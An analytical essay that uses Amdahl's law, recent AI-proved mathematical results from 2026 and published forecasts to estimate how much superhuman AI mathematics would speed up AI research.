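Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a process speeds up. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If mathematics takes 5% of the research cycle, making it instantaneous makes the whole cycle about 1.05 times as fast (1/0.95). If it takes 30%, the cycle becomes about 1.43 times as fast (1/0.7). Making mathematics ten times faster gives most of this benefit, with a speed-up of about 1.047 times in the first case and 1.37 times in the second.

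These shares are illustrative, because no laboratory has published measurements of them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a detailed list of the tasks in an AI researcher's job, modelled on a US database of occupations, which could eventually help to measure them. For most work on language models, 5% seems closer to the truth than 30%, because few of the methods in use came from long derivations.

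The same formula can be used to interpret the interviews. If 900 times as much thinking made everything except experiments practically instantaneous, a twofold speed-up would mean that experiments take half the cycle, and a 20-fold speed-up would mean that they take about 5%. So the five researchers may have agreed that experiments are the main constraint but disagreed by a factor of ten about the share of time experiments take.

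Each step's share of the research cycle also changes as other steps get faster. Suppose a cycle takes 100 days, with 5 for mathematics, 45 for other human work and 50 for running experiments. If AI makes the other human work ten times faster, the cycle drops to 59.5 days and mathematics takes 8.4% of it. Making mathematics instantaneous would then speed up the cycle by a factor of 1.09, compared with 1.05 for the original cycle.

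Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same, so it leaves out any mathematics that would change which experiments people need to run. It also assumes that the steps happen one after another, but laboratories work on many projects at once, and researchers can do mathematics for one while experiments for another are running. If every chip is already busy, finishing the mathematics sooner may only make the queue of experiments longer.

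## Would superhuman mathematics speed up AI research?

AI overtook people at solving open mathematical problems in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with internal Claude models on November 20.

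In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed at around nine in ten. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of an average result at very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation. One of the papers improved on the previous best method for multiplying large integers, which David Harvey had helped to discover. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey wrote that an automated system could now do the part of mathematical research that involves "solving hard problems" far better than any human.

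### What has reached the training of models

The best-documented benefit to training came earlier, from AlphaEvolve, a program-search system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. Google's engineers applied it to a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) that multiplied matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main language model. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel works through them in blocks, and the best block sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the sizes, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

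By Amdahl's law, these two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. Saving 1% on a run of that size is worth a lot of money, but it is equivalent to having only about 1.01 times as much compute.

It also involved no new theorem. The faster Gemini kernel does the usual multiplications in better-chosen blocks, which AlphaEvolve found by measuring running times. AlphaEvolve also discovered a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs, but the kernel doesn't use it.

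In autumn 2026 AI produced much deeper results about the basic operations of computing. One concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard method since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes very slightly fewer, and Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called it faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". On November 24 OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N√(log N) for methods that use only weighted sums of two numbers at a time.

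With a million samples, N log N is roughly 20 million and N√(log N) is 4.5 million, so the new method could at best cut the number of operations by a factor of four or five. For a trillion samples, the factor would be about six. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, points out that these figures leave out constant factors, which the paper doesn't give. They also leave out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which in real Fourier transform software takes longer than the arithmetic. OpenAI published no implementation, and nobody has shown a practical gain.

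Even a much faster Fourier transform would do little for language models. S4 used Fourier transforms to process long sequences, but nearly all of a transformer's operations are in matrix multiplication.

A lower exponent could make multiplying large matrices much faster, but only if the method's constant factor is small enough. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and Strassen's method takes about n^2.81. OpenAI proved, also in November, that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. If n is 10,000, then n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, which suggests a thousandfold saving. That estimate also ignores constant factors. If a method took, say, a million times n^2.25 operations, it would beat the usual one only when n was above 100 million, and a matrix of that size has thousands of times as many entries as Kimi K3 has parameters. Earlier methods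 with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them.

The proof also shows that no method can have a smaller exponent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected such a limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in his field. Like Carnot's limit on heat engines, the result limits how far methods can ever improve. But it applies to exact matrix multiplication, not to learning. A developer would much rather know the minimum number of multiplications a network needs to reach a given loss.

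In *Galactus the Devourer*, Ben Recht (2026) regards complexity theory, the study of how many steps a computation needs, as the clearest example of a common pattern in applied mathematics. People model a practical problem mathematically, find new puzzles in the model, and keep solving them after they have forgotten the problem. The number of operations is a good guide to running time only when arithmetic is the slow part. FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022) does more arithmetic than standard attention code but runs much faster because it moves far less data.

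OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the October release, does not mention learning theory or any use in training models. The papers cover most areas of mathematics, so some may prove relevant, and a company might keep a useful training method secret. But as of early December 2026, no developer appears to have credited an AI-written theorem with making training cheaper.

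Another result in the release, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, shows why a great theorem can have little practical effect. Leech and colleagues rate its practicality as "none". The theorem makes certain tests for prime numbers completely reliable, but engineers have relied for decades on a randomized test that doesn't need it. Each round of that test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so after 50 rounds the chance of a mistake is below one in 10³⁰.

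### Superhuman mathematics without broad automation

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton forecast a period of several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, when AI would be vastly better than people at mathematics but still worse at most white-collar jobs. Hilton works at ARC, a research organization that approaches AI safety through mathematics. By "vastly better" he meant that AI could prove or disprove in a couple of hours anything a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years.

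His main reason was that computers can check proofs. Researchers needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI for board games and video games, where scoring is automatic and takes few resources. He thought that to build AI that surpassed human mathematicians, developers would need to generate suitable problems automatically and reliably translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. Both looked within reach. By contrast, running a small business has no such automatic score, and feedback can take months.

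Hilton wrote in 2026 that, if anything, he had underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. But AI also became very good at programming during the same period, so mathematics has stood out from other work less than his forecast might suggest.

He deliberately left out any effect of AI on AI research, so his forecast doesn't cover whether mathematics would speed that research up. But he expected only a modest effect on most experimental sciences, because a lack of formal results is not their main constraint. Progress there would depend more on coding, robotics and tasks without clear right answers. Apart from the need for robotics, deep learning fits this description well.

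### Were proofs ever the constraint?

The history of deep learning mostly supports Hilton's view. The derivations behind rotary encodings and direct preference optimization are short enough for a student to follow, so a faster prover would have saved their inventors little time. The inventors still had to notice that the question was worth asking. Where a proof was difficult, having it often made little difference. Adam, for example, became the standard optimizer even though its convergence proof was wrong.

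One commenter on Hilton's forecast doubted that proofs are the main constraint even in mathematics. From talking to mathematicians, the commenter had the impression that they more often lack new ideas about what to prove.

A prover also needs a precise statement, and natural data makes it difficult to write one. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a change to the attention layers will lower the loss on web text. The network and the optimizer are programs, so they are already precise. The engineer could make the rest precise by choosing one file of text and one random starting point, and asking whether the loss after training will be below 2.0. But the obvious way to prove the answer is to do the whole training run. A shorter proof would need some general fact about text that made most of the steps unnecessary, and nobody has stated one. The engineer could instead assume that the inputs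 are random numbers from a bell curve. Short proofs are then often possible, but they may not apply to text.

Some useful questions about networks don't involve natural data. ARC runs a contest to write programs that take the weights of a random network and estimate its average output as accurately as possible with limited compute. The simplest method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the average, but halving the error then takes four times as many inputs. ARC hopes that a program can do better by analysing the weights. The best entries in the warm-up round seem to have combined variants of a method from ARC's paper with small trained networks, and language models apparently helped write many of them.

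Extending the contest to trained networks would be harder because, as Hilton explains, entrants could use a lot of compute beforehand to fit a formula that predicts the output from the weights. Such a formula would be hard to beat, even though it wouldn't explain anything about how the network works.

### What a theory could save

These objections concern the mathematics that people have done so far. Another commenter on Hilton's forecast suggested that a superhuman mathematician could help people develop a theory of deep learning, so that designers could rely on principles instead of brute-force experiments. If experiments take half of the research cycle and a theory made half of them unnecessary, the cycle would be 1.33 times as fast, compared with 1.05 times if today's small amount of mathematics became instantaneous.

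Theory has already helped AI research in small ways. It narrowed the exponent in the scaling rule for deep networks to between 0.5 and 1, so Dey and colleagues could concentrate on the two ends of that range. A theory that correctly predicted the exponents in scaling laws might have spared developers about two years of building models that were too large for their data.

The blog post *A prediction on AI and mathematics* goes much further. It predicts that AI will make many years' worth of progress on architectures and training methods soon after it surpasses human mathematicians, because mathematical ability will carry over so well to machine learning. According to the post, AI would still need some experiments, but each would be far more informative than most experiments people run now.

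Superhuman mathematics might speed up AI research, but this assumes that there is a compact theory to find. A language model's loss may depend on many unrelated facts about how people write, in which case no amount of mathematical skill would produce a short formula for it. The regularities behind learning mechanics are some evidence that a useful theory exists, but they don't show that it would be detailed enough to predict which of two versions of an attention layer would work better.

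### What becomes worth proving when proofs are cheap

People don't ask for proofs that would take a specialist years. A commenter on Hilton's forecast compared the effect of cheap proofs to the Jevons effect, in which people use more of a resource after its use becomes more efficient. In some industries, engineers might be able to describe a design mathematically but instead test prototypes because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician. The commenter imagined replacing prototypes that each took six months and $50,000 with dozens of mathematical ones in a day, for about $1,000. Leech and colleagues' cost estimate for the October results is already in that range.

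If proofs became easy to produce, AI laboratories would have at least one obvious use for them, which is checking kernels. Engineers constantly rewrite kernels to make them faster, and a subtle mistake can spoil an expensive training run. The statement to prove is precise, that the new code gives the same output as the old code for every input.

Rounding complicates even this statement. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so its output differs slightly even when the code is correct. The theorem would have to state how large a difference is acceptable.

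Proofs of this kind would make engineering faster and safer, but they wouldn't show which architecture to build. The comparison with prototypes is weaker for design questions, because a small training run often takes only hours and an engineer has little reason to wait for a proof about it. The argument is strongest for the largest runs, which developers can't afford to repeat.

### When the useful skill isn't mathematics

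Another commenter on Hilton's forecast expected substantial acceleration from AI that was superhuman at every task whose results can be checked easily and with few resources. Such a system could do a lot of coding and some small-scale research, and perhaps much more. As an illustration, the commenter guessed that fully automating research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast, though that automation would also require skill at some tasks that have no formal check.

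The same commenter suspected that the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad succeeded because of better ways of checking ordinary written arguments, not because of formal proofs. Hilton agreed that formal proofs probably weren't responsible. If developers can use similar checks for software, the same advances in training would make AI better at both mathematics and programming. Hilton expected AI's performance on easily checked software tasks to stay fairly close to its performance in mathematics, and its performance on other software tasks to lag behind.

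This argument depends on an AI's general ability, not on the theorems it proves. If a laboratory trained such a system and then deleted all its theorems, the laboratory would keep the whole speed-up, because that came from writing code and running experiments. A specialized prover that could write only formal proofs would produce the theorems but none of this speed-up.

It is hard to tell how much skill carries over from mathematics. AI improved at mathematics and programming at about the same time, but developers trained it on both. Hilton thought some transfer might already be happening in reasoning models, but he hadn't looked at ablations. He also expected transfer to weaken as AI moved into specialist areas of mathematics, where success depends more on finely tuned intuition.

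Another commenter argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The argument relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a constructive proof as a program. For example, a constructive proof that every list of numbers has a sorted version must give a procedure for sorting any such list. So a prover could write any program whose purpose someone had stated exactly, which is possible for a sorting routine or a kernel but not for "a helpful answer". A proof can also correspond to a program too slow to use unless the statement limits its running time.

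How much AI mathematics would help therefore depends on what else the system can do.

### A system that only proves theorems

If AI could only prove theorems, people would have to supply the statements to prove. Theorists could use it to settle existing conjectures, and engineers could use it to check their code. It might have found the mistake in Adam's convergence proof within hours instead of several years, although correcting that mistake hardly changed practice. It would probably speed up research at a laboratory that trains language models by a few percent.

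The speedup could be larger if a prover overturned something that researchers had taken for granted. Harvey remarks that most of the October results were expected to be true, whereas people widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplying integers. Aaronson had heard colleagues say with great confidence that the exponent for matrix multiplication was 2. When proofs take a lot of work, few people spend years trying to disprove a statement that everyone believes. The textbook warning against zero training error was a similar belief in machine learning. Simple linear models are enough to produce counterexamples, so a prover that made proofs easy might have challenged the warning in the 1990s if someone had asked it to test it.

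A large number of new theorems could also be difficult to use. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, stresses that this is not a prediction. In his story, the profession still rewards people for producing papers, so they let AI choose conjectures, prove them and check the work. Hardly anyone, including the named authors, reads the results. Formal versions of theorems also sometimes differ from the written versions in ways readers may not notice.

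AI research can benefit from a proof that nobody has read, because a method that lowers the loss is useful anyway. Engineers can apply μP's rules for scaling learning rates without following the theorems about infinite width behind them. But if a prover gave them 10,000 theorems about optimizers, they would still have to choose which of the methods those theorems suggest to test on real networks, and every test would use compute.

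### A system that also finds definitions and conjectures

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) argues that the hardest part of mathematics is often finding the right concepts. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives one of his best theorems as an example. It was straightforward to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework that made it easy to express. He later used one of the framework's definitions to solve a well-known conjecture. Solving the conjecture made his reputation, but he considers the definitions much better work.

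The theory of wide networks developed in a similar way. Yang and Hu had to define their family of scalings before they could ask which one was best, and a theorem prover would have been little use to them until they had that question.

There are infinitely many questions, but good ones can be scarce. Terence Tao (2026) compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer probably wouldn't lead to anything else. The same is true of most exact questions about a particular network and a particular file of text.

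In deep learning, a definition also has to describe something that matters in real networks. Internal covariate shift seemed a sensible concept until an experiment showed that networks could train well despite it. A system that invented concepts would therefore need measurements as well as proofs. Some of the measurements could come from past training runs, since a few developers publish their models at many stages of training.

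The potential gain is much larger than for a system that only proves theorems, but much harder to estimate. If AI discovered how to raise the exponents in scaling laws, for example, the benefit could be enormous. But it might equally produce elegant theories that apply only to networks nobody trains.

It isn't clear how good AI already is at this. Harvey praised only its ability to solve hard problems, and OpenAI's 372 results answer questions from a list of about 4,000 given to the model. But in Litt's story, AI builds theories and makes conjectures from about 2029, and mathematicians who assumed that AI would remain bad at some part of their work have often had to revise their views recently.

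Litt and Bessis worry about mathematics that nobody understands, and Hilton thinks most mathematicians would see such proofs as "meaningless trophies". A company that wanted cheaper training wouldn't mind not understanding a method, as long as it worked. Understanding matters more for predicting whether a future model would behave safely, because relying on a prediction is dangerous if nobody knows when its assumptions stop holding.

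### A system that also runs experiments

A system that could choose concepts, prove theorems and run experiments would be an AI researcher with mathematics as one of its skills. It could propose a quantity, measure it in a few small networks, derive what should happen in a larger one and test the prediction. AlphaEvolve already does a narrow version of this without the theory, because it can test every program it writes.

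An AI system with superhuman mathematical ability would very likely speed up AI research a lot, though the compute available for experiments would still limit progress. Most of the gain would probably come from better code and a better choice of experiments. Mathematics would help most where a derivation ruled out whole groups of experiments in advance, as it did for the scaling of deep networks.

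A laboratory could directly measure how much new mathematics contributes to AI research by giving two groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same compute, letting only one group use new derivations, and comparing the models they produce. Similar results would be good evidence that the mathematics was adding little, even if the agents could solve many famous mathematical problems.
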